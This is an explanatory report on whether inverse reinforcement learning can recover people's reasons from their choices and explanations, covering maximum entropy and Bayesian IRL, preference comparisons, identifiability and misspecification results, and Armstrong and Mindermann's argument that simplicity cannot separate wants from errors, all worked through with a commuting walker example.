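# Whether inverse reinforcement learning can recover reasons from natural-language explanations

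## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what an agent wanted from what it did. The agent may be an animal, a taxi driver or a person picking the better of two chatbot answers. From a record of such choices, an IRL algorithm produces a reward function, which assigns each state, action or outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The method is called "inverse" because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, supplied by a programmer, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) was the first formal treatment of the inverse problem.

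People can also explain their choices. The question in this report is whether a system can learn people's reasons from a record of what they did and their own account of why they did it. An answer has to start with the choices alone, because explanations add evidence to an inference that can already be made without them.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate IRL to revealed preference, the idea in economics that choices show what a person prefers. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, which mainly tries to recover preferences and constraints from data, with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, which usually takes the objective as given and looks for good behaviour. IRL shares the economists' aim but uses methods from reinforcement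 learning.

Stuart Russell stated the problem in 1998. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) repeats his list of what the observer has: measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. The variety of circumstances turns out to matter a good deal.

### States, features and a walker

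Most IRL papers describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the standard definition. At each step the agent is in a state, such as standing at a particular junction, and takes an action, such as turning left. The world then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The reward function assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward. The observer in IRL knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but not the reward function, and has a sample of the agent's behaviour.

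A city's road network may have hundreds of thousands of states, far too many for an observer to learn a separate reward for each. Researchers therefore often describe each state by a few features, which are measurable properties such as travel time, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The observer then only has to learn the weights.

A walker can reach work by two routes. The street takes 10 minutes and is noisy and sunny. The park path takes 14 minutes and is quiet and shaded, and the walker usually takes it. Three features describe the routes: minutes, quiet (1 or 0) and shade (1 or 0). If each minute has a weight of −0.5 and the weights of quiet and shade add up to 4, the street has a reward of 10 × −0.5 = −5 and the park path has a reward of 14 × −0.5 + 4 = −3, which is higher by 2.

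Nothing in that arithmetic depends on how the 4 divides. A walker who cares only about quiet has weights of 4 and 0, one who cares only about shade has 0 and 4, and one who likes both equally has 2 and 2. All three give the park path −3. They would make the same choices from different motives, and years of watching them choose between these two routes would not tell them apart. (Researchers have proved much more general results of this kind.)

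### If the agent always takes the best option

Ng and Russell started from the strictest assumption, that the observed policy is optimal, and worked out every reward function under which that could be true. If the reward depends only on the agent's current state, the agent collects the same reward now whatever it does next, so an action matters only through the states it leads to. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when, in every state, the action it prescribes leads on average to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University, derives the result this way from the Bellman condition, the standard test of whether a policy is optimal.

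The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy, and this depends in turn on the rewards. Writing it out in terms of the rewards gives the condition as Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, states it:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

Here $R$ lists the reward for each state, and the actions are labelled so that the policy takes $a_1$ in every state. The matrix $P_a$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ gives the value of each state, and ⪰ 0 means that every entry must be zero or more. The expression is linear in $R$, so the rewards that satisfy the condition form a region with flat sides, which can be searched efficiently by linear programming.

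For the walker, the condition is that the park path must earn at least as much as the street. With time fixed at −0.5 a minute, quiet and shade must therefore add up to 2 or more, which many pairs of weights satisfy. If the time weight is free too, the candidates also include the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and addressed it with heuristics. They preferred rewards under which the agent's action beats the next best by as wide a margin as possible, and they preferred small rewards, with most states at zero. These are sensible ways to choose a single reward, but they give an observer no new information about the agent. Applied to the walker's two weights, both preferences depend only on the sum (so long as neither weight is negative), so they don't determine how it is split between quiet and shade.

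A more practical problem is that people are inconsistent. Suppose that over 25 mornings the walker takes the park path 22 times and the street 3 times. If every choice was optimal, the two routes must earn the same reward. The weights of quiet and shade must then add up to 2, and the walker is inferred to be indifferent despite clearly and strongly preferring the park.

### Noisily rational choice

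The usual repair is to assume that the agent is noisily rational: it chooses better options more often, but it can choose any of them. In symbols, the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward,

$$P(\text{option}) = \frac{\exp(\beta \cdot \text{reward of the option})}{\text{the sum of } \exp(\beta \cdot \text{reward}) \text{ over all the options}}$$

where β measures how reliably the agent picks what it wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this formula, which they call Boltzmann-rational, to describe demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections of a robot's arm and even the act of switching a robot off.

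The exponential of −3 is about 0.0498 and the exponential of −5 is about 0.0067, so with β = 1 the park path has a probability of 0.0498 / (0.0498 + 0.0067), or 0.88, which matches 22 mornings out of 25. The probability is 0.5 at β = 0, 0.73 at β = 0.5, and above 0.99 at β = 3. As β grows without limit, only the best options keep any probability, and the formula becomes an inequality like Ng and Russell's, as Jeon and colleagues point out. Doubling β while halving every weight changes none of the probabilities, so an analyst can fix β at 1 and rescale the weights instead.

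Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential distribution over choices by assuming that an agent's choices fall short of the best available reward by some amount ε on average, and assuming as little else about the agent as possible. A larger ε gives a smaller β. This is a good argument for using the exponential when a modeller knows little about the agent, but it does not show that people choose this way. Skalse and Abate regard the standard models as too simple for human behaviour.

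The sum at the bottom of the formula also requires a list of the options, which nobody writes down when someone demonstrates a task. The observer has to guess the list, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can distort the inference. For example, if the park gates were locked on the three mornings the walker took the street, the walker made no mistakes, and their preference for the park is stronger than 22 out of 25 suggests.

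### Maximum entropy: matching the contents of the agent's routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the exponential formula in a different way. They built on Abbeel and Ng's (2004) proposal, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, to look for behaviour whose average feature counts match the agent's. If a driver's trips average three left turns and two miles of motorway, the learner's trips should too. When the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, a policy with matching counts gets the same average reward as the driver, whatever the weights are.

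Many different mixtures of routes have the same average counts, however. Ziebart and colleagues chose among them by the principle of maximum entropy: take the distribution that is as spread out as the counts allow, so that no route gets a preference that its features do not call for. For a world without chance events this gives

$$P(\text{route}) \propto \exp(\theta \cdot f)$$

where $f$ lists the route's feature counts and θ the weights. This is noisily rational choice with β = 1 and whole routes as the options.

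To fit the weights, the algorithm starts with an initial set and calculates how often the model would take each route, and from that how much of each feature the model's routes would contain. It then raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the agent's routes than in the model's, and lowers the weight of any that is less common. It repeats these steps until the amounts match. In a world without chance events, the fitting problem is convex, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a poor fit.

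In the walker example, the time weight is fixed at −0.5 and the weights for quiet and shade both start at zero. The model initially gives the park path a reward of −7 and a probability of 0.12. The walker's record includes quiet on 88% of mornings, compared with the model's 12%, and the gap for shade is the same because the two features always occur together. Both weights therefore rise by the same amount, and each stops at about 2. If the weights for quiet and shade start at 3 and 0 instead, they finish at about 3.5 and 0.5. Both results fit the data equally well, and they differ because of their starting points.

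For a much larger test of their method, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They modelled the road network as a decision process with over 300,000 states and described the road segments with 22 feature counts, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the route of each of the other 7,403 from only its start and end.

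| Model | Average share of the route's distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Best rival IRL model | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The gain is substantial over the fastest-route model and small but statistically significant over the best rival. The table measures how well the models predict. The researchers assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and wear on the car, but of these only time appears among the features, and only roughly. A learned penalty for left turns fits both a driver who fears a collision and one who merely hates waiting for a gap in the traffic, so the model predicts both equally well without identifying which reason a driver has.

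Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain a later refinement for worlds in which actions have uncertain results. Plain entropy measures the world's randomness along with the agent's, which biases the model towards actions with risky outcomes. Maximum *causal* entropy measures only the randomness in the agent's own choices, and Gleave and Toyer described this version as the most popular formulation of IRL. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) still use the basic scheme in *Masked IRL*, where they train a robot arm's reward model on the assumption that the person demonstrating is noisily rational in this sense.

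### Bayesian IRL: a probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir objected to the practice of looking for a single reward function because, they argued, a typical IRL problem holds too little information to determine one. In their example, a world with four states, the same policy makes sense whether the agent is trying to reach the first state, the second, or the third. They proposed keeping all the candidate reward functions and assigning a probability to each.

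The method is Bayes' rule. The observer begins with a prior, a probability for each reward function before seeing any behaviour. Each observed action then has a likelihood under each candidate reward $R$, which Ramachandran and Amir take to be proportional to

$$\exp(\alpha \cdot Q^*(s, a, R))$$

where $Q^*$ is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on, and α plays the same part as β. Multiplying the prior by the likelihoods, and rescaling so that everything sums to one, gives the posterior: the probability of each reward function in the light of the behaviour.

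Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the walker cares only about quiet and that the walker cares only about shade. Under either hypothesis, the walker chooses the park each morning with probability 0.88 and the street with probability 0.12. The posterior therefore stays half and half, no matter how many mornings the observer sees. This shows the ambiguity, whereas the maximum entropy fit settled on 2 and 2 even though the data did not single out those values.

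In the Bayesian version, the missing information has to come from the prior. Ramachandran and Amir list several priors. One suits problems in which most states have negligible reward. Another suits planning problems, where a few goal states have high reward and most have little. They also prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm, given a complete optimal policy, returns the most probable reward under a prior of the first kind. The older algorithm's preference for small rewards was therefore an unstated assumption about agents.

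In tests on randomly generated worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, with simulated agents that were good but not perfect, the Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. Its drawback is the amount of computation it needs. According to Gleave and Toyer, Bayesian IRL had by 2022 worked only in fairly simple environments, while methods related to maximum entropy IRL had worked on simulated robots with continuous movement.

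The two models also make slightly different predictions. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. A model of whole routes gives each path a probability of one third. A model that applies the exponential rule at every junction, as Ramachandran and Amir's does, gives the separate path one half and the other two a quarter each, because of where the fork lies. An observer who uses the wrong model will infer a preference between equally good paths because of how the streets are laid out.

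### Choosing between two options

Much of the data that engineers now collect is simpler than a route through a city. A person sees two options and says which is better. The standard model for such data is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives the probability that someone prefers A to B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{\exp(r_A)}{\exp(r_A) + \exp(r_B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

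where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two options. This is the noisily rational formula with β = 1 and a list of two. The walker's morning decision is already a case of it: the difference in reward is 2, and 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) is 0.88. In Jeon and colleagues' scheme a demonstration and a comparison differ only in the set of options, which is every possible trajectory in a demonstration and the two on display in a comparison.

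Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such comparisons to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the clip that came closer to the goal. One neural network learned a reward function from their choices, treating a clip's reward as the sum of the rewards at each moment, while a second network learned to act to earn that reward. With about an hour of human time, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which they had no obvious way to write a reward by hand.

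The researchers made one change to the formula: they assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the difference is clear. This would lower the walker's 0.88 to 0.84 and cap the probability at 0.95, however strong the preference.

Much chatbot training uses the same recipe, with people comparing two answers to a prompt. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, count this as IRL because it infers an objective from human choices. They also count direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward function and adjusts the language model's own probabilities to fit the comparisons. Comparisons are popular partly because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026)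 still describes Bradley–Terry as the common link between preferences and rewards.

According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the model assumes that only the difference in reward matters and that preferences are transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C), but real data violate both assumptions. Hwang and colleagues also observe that a comparison gives at most one bit of information about the person's reward. It records that the walker preferred the park, but not what about the park was preferable.

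### Why learn a reward and not copy the behaviour

A designer who wants a machine to act as people do could skip the reward and train a policy to copy recorded behaviour directly, a method called behaviour cloning. It needs only examples of states and the actions people took in them. Its best-known weakness is that errors compound, because one mistake takes the policy into a situation the examples do not cover, where it is likely to make another. Sun and van der Schaar quote a bound under which the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. If the policy practises in the environment while an expert supplies the right actions, the bound grows only linearly. This requires no reward function, so compounding error alone is not a reason to learn one.

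The better reason is transfer. Ng and Russell argued that a reward function describes a task more briefly than a policy does and carries over better when conditions change. If the council closes a footbridge and the park path now takes 20 minutes, its reward falls to 20 × −0.5 + 4 = −6, below the street's −5, and the predicted probability of taking it drops from 0.88 to 0.27. A copy of the walker's habit of taking the park path on 88% of mornings gives no way to predict this drop.

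How accurate the inferred reward must be depends on what the designer needs it for. Abbeel and Ng showed that their algorithm performs almost as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. That is enough for a designer who wants the same task done in the same place. Skalse and Abate point out that for imitation, it matters little whether the inferred preferences are the demonstrator's true ones, but someone who uses IRL to understand an agent's motivations needs the true preferences.

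Now suppose a new path opens beside the street. It takes 14 minutes, like the park path, and is quiet but has no trees. The ways of splitting the 4 between quiet and trees that gave the same predictions for every earlier morning now give different ones.

| Weight of quiet | Weight of shade | Park path chosen over street | Quiet, unshaded path chosen over street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
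| 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

A navigation app that had concluded the walker wanted shade would send someone who loves quiet back to the noisy street, even though it had predicted every past choice correctly. The new path can correct this error because it separates quiet from shade, which had always occurred together. An observer who began undecided between "only quiet" and "only shade" would assign a probability of 0.88 to "only quiet" after seeing the walker choose the unshaded path over the street once, and 0.98 after seeing it twice. Russell's "variety of circumstances" provides this kind of evidence when such a path is available. When none is, the observer can still ask the walker, and a truthful and accurate answer would also distinguish the two explanations.

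## What choices alone leave undetermined

The walker's choices left open how much the quiet matters and how much the shade does. Researchers call this partial identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data narrow the reward only to a set of candidates. Some differences among the candidates are harmless, and others disappear once the observer sees the agent in new surroundings. The problem is worse when the observer is wrong about how the agent chooses. If the observer assumes nothing about how the agent chooses, every reward function fits every record of behaviour.

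### Changes of reward that leave behaviour alone

The all-zero reward fits any record of optimal behaviour only if the agent may break ties however it likes. Skalse and Abate assume that an optimal agent sometimes takes each action that ties for best. Under that assumption, a walker who never takes the street cannot be indifferent between the routes, which rules out the zero reward. The zero reward also fails if choice is noisily rational, because an indifferent walker would take each route on half of the mornings.

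Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change which route is best, so if an agent never errs, an observer can't tell from its choices how strongly it wants anything. Errors provide some evidence, because a noisily rational walker with rewards ten times as large would take the street about once in 500 million mornings instead of 3 times in 25. The observer can use this evidence only if they already know β, because a larger β has the same effect on choices as larger rewards.

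Potential shaping is a less obvious change. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, called its potential, and replace the reward $R$ for moving from s to s′ by action a with

$$R_{\text{new}} = R - \Phi(s) + \gamma\,\Phi(s')$$

The agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on leaving, so the two cancel along any route. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that no choice of the potential function Φ changes which policies are optimal.

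Suppose the park path passes a pond halfway, and each half earns the walker −1.5, for a total of −3. Now suppose the pond has a potential of 10, home and work have potentials of zero, and there is no discounting. The first half then earns 8.5 and the second −11.5, but the total is still −3. Under the original rewards the pond is just a place on the way to work, while under the new ones the walker loves reaching it and hates leaving. People distinguish all the time between wanting something for itself and wanting it for what it leads to, but the walker's choices do not reveal which is the case here.

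Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom remains under the maximum causal entropy model. Suppose a town has 10 junctions with three exits each. The reward function then contains 30 numbers, one for each exit from each junction. The agent's policy supplies only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities at each junction must add up to 1. Ten numbers are missing, one for each junction, and the observer can fill them in at will:

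$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the agent takes it, $T(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that it leads to $s'$, and λ measures the noise in the agent's choices. The function $v$ gives the value of each state, which is the reward the agent can expect from there on, plus the model's small bonus for randomness. For any $v$ the observer picks, exactly one reward function gives the states those values and produces the same behaviour. An agent's choices reflect both an action's immediate reward and what it makes possible later, and Cao and colleagues regard separating the two as the fundamental challenge of IRL. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite sets of states and actions. There too, the reward can vary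 only by potential shaping, apart from rewards for things the agent never does.

When actions have uncertain results, the observer also cannot tell which result the agent was hoping for. Suppose the walker has an even chance of meeting a friend on the park path. One possible walker gains 4 from a meeting and nothing otherwise, while another gains 2 from the path itself and is indifferent to the friend. Both gain 2 on average, so they make the same choices. Skalse and Abate call replacing one set of rewards with the other S′-redistribution, because it moves reward among the possible next states, S′, without changing the average.

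They also worked out which changes go unnoticed under each of the standard models of choice.

| Change to the reward | Hidden if the agent always chooses the best? | Hidden if the agent is noisily rational, with β known? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a positive number | Yes | No |
| Potential shaping | Yes | Yes |
| S′-redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Any other change that keeps the same actions best | Yes | No |

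The results for noisily rational choice also hold for maximum causal entropy. Both models leave less of the reward function undetermined than assuming optimal choice does, because the rarer an agent's mistake is, the larger the loss it suggests.

The table does not cover the split between quiet and shade. All the splits describe the same reward function over the two existing routes, using different features, so an observer could know that function exactly without knowing which feature the walker cares about.

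### What new surroundings can settle

This ambiguity matters little to someone who only wants to assist the agent in the environment where they observed it. If the agent is noisily rational, then by Skalse and Abate's results all the candidate rewards rank every policy in the same order, so the assistant can use any of them. If the agent is always optimal, the candidates have the same best policies but can rank the rest very differently.

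The guarantee no longer holds when the surroundings change. Suppose the observer's candidate reward gives the walker 1,000 for meeting the friend and −996 for missing them. With an even chance of a meeting, the average is 2, as before. If the chance rises to 51%, the average rises to about 22, and if the chance falls to 49%, it falls to about −18. The candidate fitted the walker's behaviour perfectly at even odds, but a change of one percentage point makes it badly wrong.

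Skalse and Abate proved that this can happen after any change in the transition probabilities, however small. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, designed so that a small distance guarantees a small loss from using one in place of the other. In the changed environment, some of the reward functions that fitted the old behaviour are at the maximum distance of 1 from each other. The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided that actions affect what happens next. These are worst cases. Few observers would believe that a walker loses 996 by missing a friend, and a prior that favours moderate rewards would make this very improbable, but nothing the walker did rules it out.

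Changing an agent's surroundings also provides evidence about its reward, because rewards that explain its behavior equally well in one environment can predict different behavior in another. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh divided the ambiguity into representational and experimental parts. The representational part remains because adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number only changes the units. They showed that an observer can remove the experimental part by watching the agent in several well-chosen environments, and that the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. In a simple maze, their method for choosing environments did much better than methods that watch the agent in a single environment.

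Cao and colleagues show that two environments are enough to identify a noisily rational agent's reward, usually up to a constant, provided the environments differ enough. The agent's behaviour in each environment is consistent with a set of candidate rewards, and the true reward must be in both sets. Observing the agent under two different discount factors can also narrow the candidates in this way. If the environments are too similar, however, small errors in estimating the agent's behaviour lead to large errors in the reward. The result also applies only to rewards that depend on the state and the action. If the reward may also depend on the next state, changing the transitions between states never reveals potential shaping, and the observer needs to see the agent's behaviour under a different discount factor.

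*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions of the same sort for two or more experts who want the same thing in different environments. A single expert whose environment changes over time would also work. This second case suits people better because two commuters seldom want exactly the same things, but it requires one commuter's wants to stay fixed while the town changes. An observer may also not need to identify the reward fully. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports a proof that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee that the reward transfers to new ones even if it remains partly undetermined.

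### When the observer is wrong about how people choose

All of these results assume the observer has the right model of choice. Researchers call a mismatch between the model and the person misspecification, and some mismatch is practically certain with people. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate ask how large the mismatch can be before the inference fails. They count an inference as robust to a given mismatch if every reward it could produce is still equivalent to the true one. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies the same way.

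The assumption of perfect optimality is not robust to any mismatch by either standard. The assumption of noisily rational choice tolerates some. If the observer only needs the optimal policies, the person need only take every action sometimes and the best action most often. A walker who errs on one morning in ten, however much is at stake, meets that condition. If the observer needs the full ranking, they can safely be wrong only about β. If the walker's true β is 2 and the park is better by 1, an observer who assumes that β is 1 will infer a difference of 2, which is too large but still ranks the routes correctly.

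Errors about the discount factor or the transition probabilities are much more dangerous. Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny error in either can lead to a very wrong reward under all the standard models, and probably under most new ones. The result for the discount factor surprised them because researchers often choose that number somewhat arbitrarily. Small errors in the record of behaviour can also matter. If a walker takes the park on 51% of mornings and the observer estimates 49%, the observer infers the opposite preference. No model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward avoids this problem, but the proof relies on agents who are close to indifferent, and Skalse and Abate expect such agents to be uncommon. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of choice produced large errors in the reward and a less wrong model produced smaller ones, so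 improving the model is worthwhile even if it never becomes perfect.

Steinhardt and Evans describe what these errors look like in ordinary life in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people want. Errors can come from the list of things the person could have done, as with the locked park gates. Deciding what counts as an action also takes judgement. They imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex. It is debatable whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values, and software that labels it as an action assumes without evidence that it does.

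An observer can also be wrong about what the person knew. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the observer assumes the person knew the opening hours, the trip looks like evidence of a taste for walking rather than a wish for a drink. Someone else takes a drug that is widely known not to work. They may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. A third person keeps forgetting and resetting their passwords, and an observer whose model doesn't include forgetting might infer that the person enjoys resetting them.

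Steinhardt and Evans give a numerical example of an error about discounting. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, finishing earns her an unknown reward, and each day of delay lowers her utility by a tiny amount. A fully rational Alice would do the work on the first day or never. The simulated Alice waits until the last day, as people often do with tasks they care about.

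They compared two models of Alice. The first made the usual assumption that she chose optimally, plus some noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a probability close to 1 that the task was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished the task on the ninth day, the estimate returned to about where it had started, because the model could now explain her whole record only as very noisy behaviour. The second model allowed that Alice might be a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives extra weight to immediate costs and so keeps putting off work that they sincerely plan to do. It never assigned a high probability that she did not care.

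More data of the same sort need not correct such errors. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who believes this person loves boring tasks will predict 99% of their days correctly. An observer who understands the goal could predict all 100, but a few small mistakes about the plan would bring their accuracy below 99%. Anyone choosing between the two accounts by predictive accuracy would then pick the wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is more detailed, since people who study for an exam do not study quite like people who study for fun. They accept the point but are not fully reassured, because simple statistical models had long predicted text better than models built on grammatical theory. They suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the person's goals.

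### An agent of unknown rationality

Alice's case suggests the remedy of inferring people's errors along with their wants. Steinhardt and Evans's second model did this for one well-known error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if the observer assumes nothing about how the person chooses and tries to infer all of it.

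Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever process turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's intelligence, biases and bad habits. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the person's policy. They generously assume that the observer already knows $\pi$ completely and could predict what the person would do in every situation.

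Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Even knowing everything a person would ever do therefore rules out no reward function. As a result, an assistant meant to help that person could do very badly. A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best available policy. Whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

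A planner that ignores its input may seem like a trick, but there are several other ways to fit the same behaviour with an absurd reward. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by

$$-p(R) = p(-R)$$

so $-p$ treats every reward as if it were a penalty of the same size. If $-p$ receives the negated reward, the two minus signs cancel, and $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. A person who is good at getting what they want behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and is equally good at avoiding it.

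The walker example shows this with the formula for noisily rational choice. Negating the reward gives the park path 3 and the street 5. A walker with this reward likes every minute of walking and dislikes the quiet and the shade. Setting β to −1 makes worse options more likely, so the probability of the park path is exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−5)), which is 0.88, the same as before. The table shows Armstrong and Mindermann's other constructions applied to the same 25 mornings.

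| How the walker chooses | What the walker wants | Mornings in the park |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the better route (β = 1) | Park −3, street −5 | 88% |
| Usually takes the worse route (β = −1) | Park 3, street 5 | 88% |
| Follows a habit, whatever the rewards | Nothing: 0 for both routes | 88% |
| Always takes the route with the higher reward | 1 for the route on that day's record, 0 for the other | 88% |
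| Always takes the route with the lower reward | −1 for the route on that day's record, 0 for the other | 88% |

An app that accepted the second row would try to help by sending the walker along the longest and noisiest road in town.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's more lifelike poker example, Alice holds a full house, kings over tens, and must call or fold. Only four tens would beat her. That hand is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have judged from the odds that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he holds the four tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but calling is sensible under either, given what she believes. An observer might be able to tell which is right by seeing how she reached the decision, for example whether she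 estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the observer would still have to know which parts of her thinking represented the cards and which represented Bob.

### Why simplicity and more environments do not help

Results of this kind are common in machine learning, and researchers usually respond by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference does not rule out the perfect minimiser of a negated reward, because that hypothesis is not needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, which is the most general version of Occam's razor they know of.

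For any pair that fits the behaviour, running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program that contains the policy needs only a few extra lines to produce the habit-follower with zero reward, or the agent whose only reward is for doing what it does anyway. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be. The negated pair is about as simple as the true one, since it only adds two minus signs. These comparisons assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true pair has a very short name.

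Other versions of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the absurd pairs near the minimum. Requiring a simple reward favours the habit-follower, who has the simplest reward possible, and requiring a simple planner favours the agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A mixture of the absurd pairs would satisfy even a requirement that the planner and the reward be about equally complicated.

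Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the true pair is much more complicated than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would select against it. Their evidence is that human error is intricate. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A faithful planner would have to include such details. This is the weaker part of the argument, because a person's real wants and errors may be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate that person's behaviour, which is also complicated.

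A forecaster can use any pair of reward and planner that predicts correctly, but an assistant has to take the reward out of the pair and act on it alone, so the division between the two matters a great deal. This makes the problem more serious here than in physics, where one could describe the universe as an empty starting state plus a law that lists every event, but nobody takes this as a reason to distrust Occam's razor. Even if the conjecture is false, the negated pair is almost exactly as simple as the true one.

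Watching the person in more places does not rule out the absurd pairs, because each pair already matches what the person would do everywhere. The quiet path without trees can show whether the walker cares about quiet or shade, but not whether they like quiet and usually choose well or dislike it and usually choose badly, since both walkers take the new path over the street with probability 0.88. Amin and Singh's method depends on the agent being optimal in every environment. Without that assumption, each new environment adds another choice that every reward function can still explain.

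### Normative assumptions

The missing ingredient is clearest in Bayesian terms. To calculate how well a reward function explains a policy, the observer has to average over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

The term $P(p)$ is the probability of each planner before the observer has seen any behaviour, and without it the left-hand side cannot be calculated. Armstrong and Mindermann call the premises that fill this gap normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which rewards people are likely to have and what counts as approximately rational behaviour, and nobody can deduce them from observation alone. They are normative because they set a standard for judging choices. When people pay more for chocolate after writing down high digits from their social security number, most observers call it a bias. The same payments would also fit a sincere wish to match prices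 to that number, and ruling out this reading requires a judgement about what people sensibly want. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows only from premises about what is.

The inference may still be possible, since people guess one another's wants and mistakes and often agree. Because the theorem also applies to human observers, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. If so, a machine could in principle use them too. But people don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which gamble it was rational to choose, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

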